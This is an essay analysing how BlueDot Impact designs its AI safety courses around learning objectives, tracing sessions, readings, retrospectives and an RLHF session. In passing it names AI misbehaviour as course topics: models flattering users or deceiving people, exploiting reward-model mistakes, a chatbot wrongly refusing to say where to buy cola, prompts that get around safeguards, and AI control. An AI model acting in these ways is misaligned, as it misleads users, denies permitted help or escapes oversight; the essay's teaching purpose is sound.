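# Backward design in BlueDot Impact's AI safety courses

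## What backward design is and how BlueDot's courses began

Backward design is a way of planning a course. The designer first decides what learners should be able to do by the end, then what would show that they can do it, and only then chooses the readings and activities. The American educators Grant Wiggins and Jay McTighe popularized the method in their book *Understanding by Design*, published in 1998 and expanded in 2005.

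BlueDot Impact is a London non-profit that runs online courses on AI safety and AI governance. AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, and AI governance concerns the laws, policies and institutions that steer the technology. In 2024 Adam Jones developed BlueDot's course on AI alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend. In his published accounts of that work, he describes a practice similar to backward design but does not name its source.

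### The three stages

Wiggins and McTighe divide planning into three stages, which Ohio State University's *Using Backward Design to Plan Your Course* summarises, citing pages in the 2005 edition. In stage one, the designer identifies the desired results: what students should know, understand and be able to do when the course ends. In stage two, the designer decides on the acceptable evidence, meaning the work or answers that would show whether a student has achieved those results. The designer leaves content, teaching methods and activities until stage three, and chooses them to help students produce that evidence.

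A parent planning backward to teach a teenager to cook would start with the result, which is that the teenager can make dinner for four without help. Next, the parent would choose the evidence, such as the teenager making that dinner one evening while the parent stays out of the kitchen. The parent would then plan the lessons. These would include knife skills and minding two pans at once, but probably not the chapter on pastry that the teenager would cover by working through a cookbook from the beginning.

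In stage two, designers have to say what would count as evidence of the result they want, and they soon find out whether that result was clear enough to aim at. For this reason, Ohio State University advises teachers to write three to seven broad goals, using verbs such as "understand" that describe something nobody can observe directly, and then to list several observable outcomes under each. In its sample course on climate change, one goal is to understand the impacts of climate change, and one observable outcome is to explain why some regions suffer more than others. Outcomes of this kind are learning objectives, or statements of what a participant should be able to do after a session or course. Drafting an assignment may also show the teacher that an objective needs rewriting.

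### Coverage, activities and understanding

Wiggins and McTighe criticized two teaching habits. One is coverage, where the teacher works through content because it is in the textbook or the subject has always included it. The other is choosing activities for their appeal, without asking what students will learn from them.

Ohio State University describes an invented "Professor Buckeye" who plans a new course by listing topics that he feels comfortable teaching and that students might like, asking colleagues which textbook they used, and adapting assignments from his last course. These steps are reasonable, but he could complete them all without asking what his students should be able to do afterwards. The University at Albany's *Moving Forward with Backward Course Design* notes that an instructor can present all the planned content while students learn nothing. No semester is long enough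 for a whole subject, so designers always have to cut something. Objectives give them a principle for choosing what to cut, which a plan based only on coverage lacks.

The results Wiggins and McTighe wanted went beyond recall. On their account, a student who understands an idea can use it in a situation the teacher never rehearsed, which educators call transfer. For example, a teenager who understands cooking, rather than just having memorised one recipe, can still make dinner when the shop has run out of tomatoes. *What Grant Wiggins Might Say About AI and Understanding by Design* (McTighe, 2025), which McTighe edited from an AI draft, describes the aim as "understanding and transfer, not just coverage". The distinction between recall and understanding matters most in stage two, because a quiz on definitions can test recall, but testing understanding requires an unfamiliar problem.

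Backward design is popular, but how much it improves learning is uncertain. Ohio State University, which recommends the method, refers to a "limited number of studies" comparing methods of course design, and says only that students in backward-designed courses may do better. Some of the other research it cites found that teachers felt better prepared and that curriculum experts rated their plans more highly. Better plans ought to lead to more learning, but these findings don't show that they do.

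### Tyler, Bloom and Biggs

The idea of starting from objectives is much older than the book. In the early 1930s the educational researcher Ralph Tyler was helping colleagues at Ohio State University get better information from their assessments, and his 1934 article on college biology contained a sketch of the approach. Wiggins and McTighe credit Tyler as the originator of behavioural objectives, which describe what a student does. In *Basic Principles of Curriculum and Instruction* (1949), Tyler asked four questions of any curriculum: what purposes it should serve, what learning experiences would serve them, how to organise those experiences, and how to tell whether students had attained the purposes. Assessment comes last in that sequence, whereas Wiggins and McTighe put the decision about evidence of learning before any decision about teaching.

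Benjamin Bloom's 1956 taxonomy gave course designers a vocabulary for learning objectives. It ranks kinds of learning by cognitive complexity, according to the University at Albany. In the 2001 revision by Lorin Anderson and David Krathwohl, the six levels are remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create. Each level has typical verbs, so designers can quickly see whether their objectives are all at the lowest levels. For example, an objective that begins with "define" requires memory, while one that begins with "critique" requires judgement.

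John Biggs, an Australian educational psychologist, proposed a related principle in the 1990s called constructive alignment. "Constructive" refers to the view that students build their own understanding through what they do, and "alignment" means that objectives, teaching activities and assessment should match. If the objective is to compare two policies, students should practise comparing policies and then compare two new ones in the exam. Backward design prescribes an order of planning, whereas Biggs set a standard for the finished course. A designer could start from favourite readings, revise until everything matched, and meet that standard without having planned backward. So even if BlueDot's courses are well aligned, that is only weak evidence that they were planned backward.

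### From a reading group to BlueDot Impact

BlueDot's courses grew out of a casual reading group on technical AI safety papers that Jamie Bernardi, later one of BlueDot's co-founders, ran in Cambridge, England. Newcomers could not follow the discussion and did not return, while the regulars kept explaining the same basic ideas. Dewi Erwan, another future co-founder, noticed the problem and began work on an introductory curriculum with Richard Ngo, then a PhD student at Cambridge. Erwan had tried it with a couple of local groups when the pandemic arrived, and so opened applications online. For the second run of the course, 230 people from around the world applied.

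Bernardi started running the courses in 2021, under the name AI Safety Fundamentals. He planned to continue doing research on the side, but demand grew too quickly. The founders set up BlueDot Impact in August 2022 with a seed grant from a philanthropic foundation.

Ngo's curriculum was structured as a reading list with discussion. It ran for eight weeks and ended with a project. Each week, participants spent about two hours on the core readings and one exercise, then met in groups of four to six for an hour and a half. For each week, Ngo supplied a summary of the key ideas, core and optional readings, exercises, notes and discussion prompts. The listed parts did not include learning objectives. The week on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-like abilities, opened by explaining why the concept mattered and went straight to five readings, each with an estimated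 reading time.

This was still quite different from Professor Buckeye's approach. In one exercise, Ngo asked participants to invent a small experiment that could demonstrate goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI system trained on a sound reward learns to pursue the wrong goal. Participants could not do this by repeating the reading, so the exercise required what Wiggins and McTighe call transfer, although Ngo had not written an objective that called for it.

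The governance course began as one optional week of the alignment course. According to BlueDot Impact's job advert *AI Governance Specialist* (2023), demand for that week led the organisers to develop a standalone course in 2022, although they had released a first governance curriculum by the end of November 2021.

### The alignment iterations of 2023 and 2024

The alignment course ran in March 2023 (BlueDot Impact, 2024) and did not run again for a year. BlueDot Impact (2024) describes the March run as the first in which participants attempted projects, although Ngo had already set aside several weeks for them. The organisers were unhappy with how they had handled the project phase, the closing weeks when participants produce their own work. They had emphasised career planning, but later concluded that participants should do research, because skills practised on one kind of task transfer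 poorly to another.

Jones worked on the course as BlueDot's Technical AI Specialist; BlueDot Impact (2025) reports that he has since moved to a safety role at the AI company Anthropic. The March 2024 iteration had a preparatory "week 0" on machine learning, seven main sessions and four project sessions. For June 2024, BlueDot dropped week 0 because participants kept confusing it with their icebreaker meeting. It also added a session on robustness, unlearning and control, which brought the learning phase (the weeks of readings, exercises and discussions) to eight sessions. Jones (2024) reports in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* that this iteration lasted until October. Another began that month, and Jones discusses the topics it left out in *What we didn't cover in our October 2024 AI Alignment course*.

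The basic format changed little. BlueDot Impact (2024) describes cohorts of five to eight participants who work through the readings and exercises on their own, then meet weekly with a facilitator.

### Learning goals before 2024

Someone gave the alignment course learning objectives before Jones did. One participant's notes from the 2023 version open with a list headed "Learning Goals". The week titles in the notes, such as "Reward misspecification and instrumental convergence", match the units in BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment (2023)* (2023) and differ from those in Ngo's older curriculum. The wording also suggests that a course designer wrote the goals. One goal is to contrast modern machine learning with "your blueprint for AGI", a phrase few people would use in notes to themselves.

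These goals cover a good part of Bloom's scale. In the first week, participants were to define foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks), describe the state of the art, propose what abilities a system would need to count as artificial general intelligence, and evaluate how likely moving beyond today's machine learning was to bring qualitatively different behaviour. One goal in the second week was to predict how reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgements of their output, could go wrong "given an arbitrary environment and task", which is close to a textbook statement of transfer.

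One set of notes is thin evidence, and BlueDot's overview page for the 2023 course lists unit titles without goals. Still, the matching titles and the phrasing make it likely that BlueDot wrote these goals and added them to the course between Ngo's last version in late 2022 and the 2023 run. If so, the 2024 redesigns continued an existing practice. The notes don't show whether the course designers wrote the goals before choosing the readings or afterwards, to fit them.

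Bernardi later recommended the practice to people building courses in young research fields, advising them to set clear learning objectives for each class or module and explain how every resource relates to them. Bernardi also advised them to use Bloom's taxonomy to judge what level of complexity learners are ready for, have learners practise the relevant skills, and give them feedback. Bernardi presented all this as the science of learning and did not mention Wiggins and McTighe. The same advice says that much of the value of designing a course lies in curating the best materials, which is nearer to Ngo's starting point than to Wiggins and McTighe's. The two ideas are compatible if designers use the objectives to judge which materials are best.

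### The missing link to the book

In *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, Jones (2024) reports that building the curriculum took more time than any other task. He lists the steps in order: the overall structure, the learning objectives for each session, resources to serve those objectives (some of which BlueDot had to write itself), and finally the exercises and plans for group activities. His *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024) gives better evidence of backward design, because it describes a decision rather than a list of steps. Jones kept the learning objectives fixed and looked for replacements for some of the lowest-rated readings, but found no better ones that would "hit the same learning points".

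BlueDot's job adverts also list goals first, though staff need not carry out duties in the order listed. In the governance advert of late 2023 and in BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Specialist* (2024), BlueDot wanted someone to determine "the goals and narrative" of a course, prioritise papers, and design the learning experience. The duties in a later advert, BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Program Manager*, included turning the needs of the field into "concrete learning objectives".

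Jones doesn't mention backward design, Wiggins or McTighe in either of his March 2024 retrospectives. He was willing to name a technique when he had one in mind, as in *What is writing to learn?* (Bernardi and Jones, 2024), which explained an exercise in which participants write out their own conclusion on a topic. The omission therefore makes it slightly less likely that he deliberately borrowed from Wiggins and McTighe's book, but only slightly, since he wrote the retrospectives mainly for himself and a colleague, and people rarely cite textbooks in notes of that kind. He could have picked up objectives-first planning from Bernardi, whose draft advice he gave feedback on, from the 2023 course, or from almost any guide to teaching.

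Jones's order of work also differs from Wiggins and McTighe's. They decide what will count as evidence of learning before choosing any content, which is the most distinctive part of their approach. Jones lists resources before exercises, which is closer to Tyler's 1949 sequence.

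## Deciding what participants should be able to do

On 16 September 2024, Jones published a plan for an introductory course that had learning objectives for every session and no readings. The plan is listed in BlueDot Impact's *Blog* index as "Modular AI Safety courses proposal". Jones wanted to split BlueDot Impact's long alignment and governance courses into shorter courses that people could take separately. The first would be a five-session introduction to transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society on a large scale.

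Twelve of the plan's eighteen objectives begin with "define", "state", "list", "explain" or "describe". These verbs come from the two lowest levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which is reasonable for an introduction. Two objectives require participants to evaluate something. All but a few of the eighteen would give a designer a fair idea of what to look for in a participant's answer.

### A checkable objective and a vague one

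One objective for the first session was to "Define key ML terms including weights, biases, parameters, neurons and activations", where ML means machine learning. Two people marking the same answer would probably agree on whether it met this objective, and a designer would know to choose a reading that explains those five terms. But a participant could memorise the definitions without knowing how a neural network learns, so Jones added another objective, which asked participants to explain at a high level how gradient descent trains a network by adjusting its weights to reduce its errors.

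The objective for the session on benefits is to "imagine what a positive AI future might look like". A facilitator can't observe whether a participant has done this, and a few seconds of imagining would be enough to meet the objective. It also doesn't help a designer choose between an article on drug discovery and a science fiction story. A better version would be: "Describe one way AI could improve people's lives in the next twenty years, say who would gain and who might lose, and name two things that would have to go right first." A participant could do this in 200 words, and a facilitator could quickly see if part of the answer was missing. The designer would also know to find readings that discuss obstacles as well as benefits.

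If Jones wanted participants to feel that a good future was worth working for, the rewritten objective loses that, because a paragraph on winners and losers won't show whether they feel it. He could then keep the imagining as an activity and write a separate objective for what it should achieve.

Two more of the eighteen begin with "understand", the verb that Ohio State University reserves for broad goals. BlueDot also mixed its verbs this way before Jones's redesign. Its *Resources* page for the 2023 unit on reward misspecification, where training rewards behaviour that the designers did not want, has nine objectives, two of which begin with "understand". One of the nine also appears in the participant's notes from 2023, which confirms that the goals in those notes came from BlueDot.

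Two of the nine objectives concern inverse reinforcement learning, a way of inferring people's goals from their behaviour. Yet BlueDot told participants to leave the two readings on that technique until they understood everything else in the unit. This is an odd way to treat a technique that everyone is expected to learn. BlueDot may have written these objectives to fit a reading list it already had.

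### The overlap between the two courses

Each of the two long courses had four weeks of icebreakers and introductory material, four weeks of core content and five weeks of projects. Only the core weeks differed much. Jones put the shared part at almost two-thirds of each course, though he added that the exact figure depends on how similar the projects are. Nine weeks out of thirteen is slightly more than two-thirds. Some people who took both complained about the repetition, which also made others wary of applying for the second. Staff also had to keep two versions of similar sessions up to date.

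Jones noticed the duplication while designing a third course, on AI regulation, when he realised he was redesigning the introductory sessions again. The list of objectives helped him say exactly where the overlap was. If two sessions are both meant to leave participants able to explain the benefits of AI, anyone who takes both is repeating work, even if the readings differ. Jones noted beside each proposed session which existing session it resembled.

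His plan would have replaced the first two or three taught sessions of both courses with the shared introduction, and removed the governance session from the alignment course. The project phase would have become a separate course that people could skip or repeat. The introduction would have been self-paced and open to anyone, with automatically graded assignments and no facilitator.

Many of Jones's reasons had little to do with learning. Applicants could wait three months for a course to start, and only about half of those who reached the application form from LinkedIn advertisements completed it. But he did use an objective to address his worry that a choice of modules would confuse participants. They would face the choice only after the last introductory session, where one objective was to choose next steps suited to their background and aspirations.

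BlueDot adopted much of the content quickly. According to BlueDot Impact's *Launching a 5-day Intro to Transformative AI course* (2024), the new course ran for three hours a day from 2 to 6 December 2024. The units in its *Intro to Transformative AI* follow the proposal closely, except that they cover benefits before risks, as the governance course already did.

| Proposed session | Closest existing session | Unit in the new course |
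|---|---|---|
| 1. How do we build AI systems? | Alignment, first half of session 1 | 1. How AI systems work |
| 2. What AI systems are people building, and why? | Alignment, second half of session 1 | 2. What AI systems are people building and why? |
| 3. Risks of AI | Governance, session 3 | 4. The Risks of AI |
| 4. Benefits of AI | Governance, session 2 | 3. The Promise of AI |
| 5. What is AI safety | New, with some similarity to alignment session 2 | 5. Contributing to AI safety |

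The course's format was nearly the opposite of what Jones had proposed. Its sign-up page listed 20 places, filled by application, with expert facilitators. An undated listing titled *Intro to Transformative AI*, on the effective altruism movement's website, describes the course as self-paced and open to people without experience, so BlueDot Impact may have adopted Jones's format later.

BlueDot still offered a 12-week governance course alongside AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Governance Fast-Track*, a 15-hour course, and sent people who wanted the foundations to the new introduction. Projects eventually became separate from the courses. Graduates of BlueDot Impact's 2026 course, *Technical AI Safety*, can apply for a Project Sprint to work with an expert on a contribution to the field.

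### Motivation, skills and context

Besides the objectives for each session, BlueDot had a purpose for the whole course. In the June 2024 retrospective, Jones described it as producing more people with the motivation, skills and context to have a positive impact on important problems. He then made what he called a subjective judgement of how well the course had done on each of the three, using interviews with participants, conversations with facilitators, project submissions and some participants' first steps after the course.

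The results were best for context, by which he meant knowledge. Most of the participants he interviewed could recall the gist of the main techniques, which is good evidence that they remembered the material, though using a technique takes more than recalling its gist.

On skills, Jones rated the course "okay, but not excellent", and admitted that BlueDot had not been intentional enough about which ones it was developing. At different times it had tried to improve three:

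- **Critical thinking.** Discussions helped somewhat, but Jones thought they were not very direct practice and suggested using deliberate practice, which means repeated work on a specific weakness.
- **Written communication.** BlueDot gave participants a write-up template and more feedback, and published the judging criteria earlier. Jones saw a small improvement on March.
- **Research taste,** or telling good research ideas from bad ones. Most participants went from "poor" to "okay", and Jones thought a template for project proposals had helped.

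Hiring managers had told BlueDot that people trying to enter AI safety often lacked these skills. Jones still wondered whether an alignment course was the right place to teach them. BlueDot could have admitted only people who already had them, but few applicants did. Jones also noted that BlueDot should probably write down its reasons for choosing these three skills.

This looks like a failure at the first stage of backward design. If BlueDot had set an objective such as "given three project ideas, choose the most promising and defend the choice", it would have had to decide where participants would practise choosing. Without such an objective, participants' research taste depended largely on what they picked up during their projects.

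Motivation was also "okay". Participants often failed to grasp the impact of catastrophic risks, or misunderstood which parts of AI safety BlueDot thought they should work on. Jones tried to correct this through the projects, but found that wasn't enough and planned to change session 2.

### Session 2

Session 2, "What is AI alignment?", was the only session in June whose resources had an average rating of 4 out of 5 or lower. Jones thought it met its objectives less well than the other sessions did, and that the objectives themselves were "not incredibly clear". When facilitators reported that the course might not make its focus on catastrophic risks clear enough, he agreed and blamed this session in particular.

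In the March version, session 2 had several activities but no clear aim. BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan*, written for facilitators, begins its description of the session with "covers the challenge of AI safety and AI alignment", which is a topic rather than an outcome. Participants first voted on claims such as "Good AIs will protect us from bad AIs" and discussed their disagreements, then taught each other case studies of misaligned systems. Neither activity required anyone to explain how misalignment could lead to a catastrophe.

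The teaching activity had its own precise objective, which was for the learner to explain from memory, after a few minutes with a partner, what a system should have done, what it did, and which type of misalignment this was. In outer misalignment, the designers specify the wrong goal, while in inner misalignment the system learns a different goal from the one they specified.

But a precise objective can still be a poor one. In the blog post *Blue Dot AI Alignment Course* (late 2024), a participant describes a cohort that could not classify a seemingly simple example because its members could make a case for either type. The participant concluded that recognising and managing misalignment mattered more than naming it.

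A better objective for the session might be "Explain to a friend how a capable AI system with a slightly wrong goal could cause a catastrophe, and identify the weakest step in the argument." The March plan came close, but it only asked participants to reflect on whether they would feel comfortable explaining the alignment problem to a friend. The blogger could probably have managed the first half of the objective. The post describes the session as building a case for worry, summarises that case, and objects that one reading's account of scheming models is unrealistic. This is one person's account, but it suggests that some participants understood the argument about catastrophic risk by then.

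### A session added to fill a gap

The session BlueDot added for June 2024 covered making models resist inputs designed to break them (adversarial robustness), removing dangerous knowledge from them (unlearning), and limiting the harm they could do even if misaligned (control). If BlueDot had planned this session backward, it would have started from something graduates needed to do but could not.

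BlueDot Impact (2024) gave other reasons. The course did not cover robustness and unlearning, which were active research areas that participants had asked about. Control did not fit well in the governance session, which was too full. An extra session would also make the course as long as most other BlueDot courses. Most of these reasons concern coverage and tidiness, but BlueDot also argued that robustness and unlearning mattered for preventing catastrophic misuse and loss of control.

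Coverage can be a good reason to include a topic. If participants should be able to compare the main approaches to AI safety, a course that omits one of them doesn't fully meet its objective. But the designer then has to say which approaches are the main ones and how well participants should know them.

After the iteration, Jones considered cutting control again, because later sessions did not build on it, good resources were scarce, and people could learn it fairly easily afterwards. He also thought the extra week had probably lowered attendance. Objectives clearly shaped which readings BlueDot chose for each session, but they had less influence on which sessions the course included.

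### What the course was for

One facilitator suggested that the techniques in the June course did not help people understand how to address the fundamental problems underlying alignment. Jones recorded the comment but did not answer it. BlueDot's treatment of agent foundations comes closest to an answer. Agent foundations is theoretical research that uses mathematics and philosophy to work out how powerful AI agents might behave.

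Agent foundations was unit 8 of BlueDot Impact's 2023 course. By June 2024, BlueDot Impact listed it among the topics it had left out, explaining that an eight-week part-time course can't cover everything. In the same note, it acknowledged that future AI systems may not resemble today's neural networks and that the field has no agreed definition of alignment. Both points are arguments for teaching the subject, but BlueDot Impact still listed it as omitted in October.

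Some critics thought the removal showed that the course was steering people toward experimental work in AI companies' safety teams. Defenders of the removal replied that most newcomers would gain little from one week of difficult theory, and that theory seems less urgent if powerful AI is close. This defence is reasonable for a course that prepares people for technical jobs, but weaker if graduates should be able to say why alignment might be hard in principle. Lens Academy, a non-profit that teaches about misaligned superintelligence, has a related complaint that people finish broad introductions to AI safety unable to explain why alignment is "genuinely hard".

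Other participants objected to the emphasis on careers in about 1% of the feedback responses on the March 2024 iteration, and one described the last few lessons as out of character with an otherwise educational course. Jones replied that understanding career paths counts as education, and that BlueDot had stated on the course pages that the course was for people interested in technical AI safety research. He agreed only to consider smoothing the transition. His reply is a good answer to someone who enrolled, because BlueDot was open about the course's purpose. But BlueDot surveyed only people it had accepted, so the survey could not show how many others the career focus had put off.

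### The case against fixing objectives in advance

Educators have disputed the value of objectives for decades. In 1967 the American art educator Elliot Eisner argued that teaching produces more outcomes than anyone can list beforehand, and that in some subjects the teacher could not have predicted the best work. He accepted objectives for teaching known skills, but suggested that for other purposes teachers describe an experience, such as a visit to a zoo, and leave open what students would take from it. "Imagine what a positive AI future might look like" makes more sense as a description of an experience than as a test.

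Lawrence Stenhouse, a British curriculum researcher, went further in the 1970s. He thought that education, unlike training, succeeds when it makes what students later do less predictable. In his Humanities Curriculum Project, teenagers discussed subjects such as war while the teacher chaired and stayed neutral. His argument applies to BlueDot's aims for motivation, because if a course is meant to convince people that catastrophic risk deserves their careers, someone who weighs the evidence carefully and disagrees counts as a failure.

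The usual answer is that an objective can set a standard for the work while leaving the conclusion open. One of Jones's objectives was to evaluate potential scenarios for the risks of advanced AI, and a participant could meet it by arguing that every scenario was implausible. Designers can also revise objectives between iterations, as BlueDot did. These points answer much of Stenhouse's objection, but designers may still favour objectives that are easy to write down and check. The June 2024 course was strongest on knowledge and weaker on research taste, which would fit such a preference, although taste is also harder to teach.

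### Starting from the roles graduates should fill

In 2025 BlueDot started its course planning a step earlier, with the work it thought the world needed. BlueDot Impact (2025) reports that after OpenAI announced its o3 reasoning model in December 2024, staff decided their courses were not comprehensive enough. They interviewed more than 50 experts and divided AI safety work into five layers of defence: preventing the training of dangerous models, detecting dangerous capabilities, constraining dangerous actions, withstanding attacks, and adapting society to advanced AI.

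BlueDot named roles for each layer, including treaty negotiators, capability evaluators and crisis responders. It told the specialists it was hiring to first identify what was blocking progress in their area, then recruit people who could help, design courses to train them, and place them in jobs. This order resembles backward design on a larger scale, since the gap in the field determines the role, which determines the training.

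However, to turn a job title into learning objectives, someone still has to work out what a capability evaluator, for example, does day to day and which parts of that work a short course can teach. In its 30-hour Technical AI Safety course in 2026, BlueDot promises a "working understanding" of the main problems and approaches, which is the kind of knowledge it was already teaching well in 2024. For the rest of what participants need, BlueDot relies partly on support outside the course. It looks for promising participants, introduces them to hiring managers and fellowship leads, and gives some of them grants.

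BlueDot Impact now recommends that people take a shared course before its governance and technical courses, much as Jones had proposed. BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* describes this 25-hour course, which is meant to leave participants with an opinion on which threats matter, early ideas about solutions, and concrete next steps. A facilitator could check the opinion by asking participants to defend it, and Stenhouse would have less to object to because BlueDot does not say which opinion they should hold.

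BlueDot has also consulted employers. BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026) includes a post about the hiring needs of more than ten AI safety organisations. According to the post's title, they most need "people who can hit the ground running". This is a demand for skills, which Jones thought BlueDot had not planned carefully enough in its 2024 course. Employers are a good source of objectives for jobs that already exist, but probably a worse one for fields such as agent foundations, where few organisations are hiring and a shortage of researchers would not show up in vacancies.

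## Choosing the evidence, readings and exercises

Experts and employers can tell a course designer what graduates need, but the designer still has to turn that into a week of coursework. BlueDot's 2024 session on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a good example to trace from start to finish because Jones later checked what participants remembered of it.

### How RLHF works

Developers start with a model that has learned to predict text from the internet. They have it write several answers to the same prompt, and people say which they prefer. The developers use many of these comparisons to give each answer a score, much as chess players get Elo ratings from their wins and losses. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these scores, so that people don't have to judge every new answer.

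Next, the developers train the original model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, often with the proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm. If they did only this, the model might learn to produce gibberish that happens to score well, so they subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the model's answers move away from what it would have written before this training. This difference is commonly measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

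### From objectives to activities

BlueDot had objectives for this session but does not seem to have published them. In the notes to its podcast *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2024), it told participants that everything in one paper was "relevant to this week's learning objectives". BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3* lists the readings but not the objectives, and BlueDot gives only a guiding question for the session: "Why do AI systems today mostly do what we want?" A student group at MIT has published objectives for its own session on RLHF, *Week 2*, listing what participants should be able to do by the end.

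The objectives in this table are reconstructions from BlueDot's readings and its March 2024 session plan, and BlueDot's own wording was probably different.

| Reconstructed objective | Main reading | Exercise or activity | Evidence of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain how RLHF trains a model | A video about GPT-2 and an illustrated article | Summarise RLHF without notes | A correct account of the steps |
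| Plan how to use RLHF for a new task | The illustrated article | Design an assistant that follows Wikipedia's style | A workable plan |
| Explain how AI feedback can replace some human feedback | A paper on constitutional AI | Revise the plan for a team with no style experts | A sensible revision |
| Explain why RLHF can go wrong | A paper on open problems in RLHF | Diagnose a problem and reproduce it in a chatbot | A plausible cause |

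The four core resources took an estimated two hours and 20 minutes. The video describes training with a "values coach" and a "coherence coach", and BlueDot asked participants to match these to parts of the more technical article. The values coach is the reward model, and the coherence coach is the penalty for moving too far from the original model.

Before the session, participants planned how to use RLHF to build an assistant that writes in Wikipedia's house style. In the session, according to BlueDot Impact, they had four minutes to summarise the plan without their notes. Pairs then discussed what they would do if they couldn't find people who knew the 50,000-word style guide well. This led them to constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic in which a model judges answers against a list of principles. Anthropic's paper applies the method to harmful answers, so participants had to adapt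 it to a problem they hadn't read about.

For the second half, BlueDot listed ten problems with models trained by RLHF. In one, a chatbot repeats the user's opinions back to them. In another, it refuses to say where to buy "coke" because it mistakes cola for cocaine. Each participant chose a problem, guessed why RLHF might cause it, and said whether it was outer misalignment, inner misalignment or neither. They explained their reasoning to a partner, looked for fixes with a different partner, and tried to make a real chatbot fail in the same way. BlueDot had reproduced eight of the ten problems with ChatGPT 3.5.

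Each reconstructed objective has a reading, some practice and a possible source of evidence, so the session was well aligned. It was weaker at checking participants' work. Participants typed their summaries into a shared document, but BlueDot's plan had no step for marking them, and facilitators had ten minutes to discuss the whole exercise with the group.

### What participants remembered

About eight weeks after the session, Jones interviewed participants in the June 2024 iteration and asked them to explain RLHF. BlueDot Impact reports that most gave an accurate but slightly vague account. They knew that people rate a model's answers and training then makes the model produce more of the kind they rate highly. They also knew that this can go wrong, because people often prefer answers that flatter them or only look correct.

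Few could explain in detail how the feedback changes the model. Some mentioned Elo scores, the reward model or reinforcement learning. Jones was looking for all the steps explained above, from people's comparisons to the penalty for changing the model too much.

Jones invited several people who had dropped out, but none replied. Everyone he interviewed had completed the learning phase, so a typical person who started the course probably remembered less than the interviewees. BlueDot did not say how many people he interviewed.

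Whether this result is a failure depends on the objective. Most participants fell short if they were supposed to explain how people's judgements turn into changes in a model, but most succeeded if they only had to say why AI systems mostly do what we want and how that can go wrong. The ideal answer suggests that Jones wanted participants to explain the steps, but the general idea is enough to answer the session's guiding question.

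Some steps in RLHF matter more than others. Few participants will need to know the name of the PPO algorithm, but the reward model is central to why RLHF can fail. It is an imperfect substitute for human judgement, and the model being trained can learn to exploit its mistakes. A better objective would be to "explain why developers train a reward model, and give an example of how a model could score well without doing what people want." The result is disappointing by this standard, because most participants could give examples of failure but few could describe the reward model step, which explains some of those failures.

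Jones also had no earlier answers to compare these with, so he could not tell whether people had forgotten the steps or never learned them. A participant in a later iteration described the reward model, PPO and the KL penalty in detail in *Blue Dot AI Alignment Course*, but could consult the readings. Some of the people Jones interviewed said they had thought back to a diagram from the course. If BlueDot wanted participants to remember the steps, it could have asked them to redraw that diagram from memory a few weeks later.

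### How BlueDot chose and replaced readings

Jones counted higher ratings for readings as an improvement only if participants still met the learning objectives. This rule influenced what BlueDot did with the least popular readings from March 2024. BlueDot removed an article about the chip maker Nvidia, but kept one about trends in computing power and another about getting feedback, which were among those Jones had been unable to replace. It also publicly asked for a better introduction to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally.

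Ratings often reflected the reader's situation more than the quality of the resource. Very low ratings came about equally from people who found the content too easy and people who found it too hard, sometimes for the same resource. One participant gave one star to advice they thought was good but couldn't use yet.

Star ratings can also miss misunderstandings. BlueDot Impact estimated in *AI safety articles we would like to exist* that about half of those who read the article "Zoom In" came away confused about two of its main concepts, features and circuits. A feature is something a neural network detects, such as a dog's head, while a circuit is a group of connected features that work together. Many readers thought a circuit was just a feature for a more abstract idea. In the March session, BlueDot asked pairs to explain the difference, which can reveal this confusion. BlueDot Impact's *Unit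 6* still includes "Zoom In" but puts a general introduction to the field before it.

Where nothing suitable existed, BlueDot wrote its own explainers. It did this for scalable oversight, which covers ways to help people supervise AI on tasks that are hard for them to judge. It also wanted a short article on why RLHF doesn't solve alignment, because it taught the reasons in scattered pieces and participants still often ended up slightly confused. The academic paper on the subject was long and did not make clear which problems mattered most. BlueDot listed four points a new article should explain:

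- models that tell people what they want to hear
- models that deceive people
- prompts that get around a model's safeguards
- how easily people can remove the safeguards from models they can download

BlueDot Impact's *RLHF limitations for AI safety* covers all four. It has only two paragraphs on how RLHF works, which is about right for an article meant to explain its limits.

Participants thought BlueDot's explainers were some of the best resources on the course. But if the people who write the objectives also write the readings, participants get less practice with research papers, and they will need that practice if they go into research. *Unit 2* of a later BlueDot course has just 35 minutes of core resources on training safer models, and the constitutional AI paper and the illustrated article on RLHF are now optional.

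That change matters because few people read optional material. In March 2024, most of the further resources had about 20 readers or fewer. A reading therefore has to be core if an objective depends on it.

BlueDot made the same distinction when it removed week 0, the preparatory week on machine learning, which had no discussion session. For June, it moved the key content into week 1 and shifted some of week 1 into week 2 to balance the workload. It made other readings optional after realising that participants didn't strictly need them to understand the rest of the course. BlueDot made the change mostly for administrative reasons, but a backward designer would also have judged the readings by whether participants needed them.

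### What the activities can show

Participants often named teach-swap-explain as one of their favourite activities. Before the session, each person researches an example, such as one approach to scalable oversight. In pairs, one person teaches their example for seven minutes without looking at their notes, while the other asks questions until they can explain it themselves. They then swap roles. When the group comes back together, the facilitator picks two to four people to explain what their partners taught them, and each partner says whether the explanation is right.

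BlueDot told the teachers to put their notes away because people remember things better after recalling them. For the session on scalable oversight, learners had to explain what an approach was, why it might not work, and how much it would help at best.

A good explanation shows that the learner understood their partner and can repeat the main points a few minutes later, but not that the partner was right. If the partner has misread a paper, they will approve a summary that repeats the error unless the facilitator notices. Some participants found breakout rooms less useful for very technical topics because neither person might know the answer. One disliked teach-swap-explain because others in the cohort had sometimes done little research or had chosen the same example. In a cohort of eight, at least half never explain anything to the group.

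In June 2024 BlueDot added comprehension questions to each session of the learning phase, which participants marked themselves. *Week 3 Reinforcement Learning from Human AI Feedback*, one participant's notes, has a heading for "RLHF in my own words" followed by one for a comprehension check. Participants can use questions like these to find out quickly what to reread. The answers are weaker evidence for BlueDot of what participants understand, because someone who has misunderstood a topic may mark a wrong answer as correct. During that iteration, the course website also often cut off or lost people's responses to exercises.

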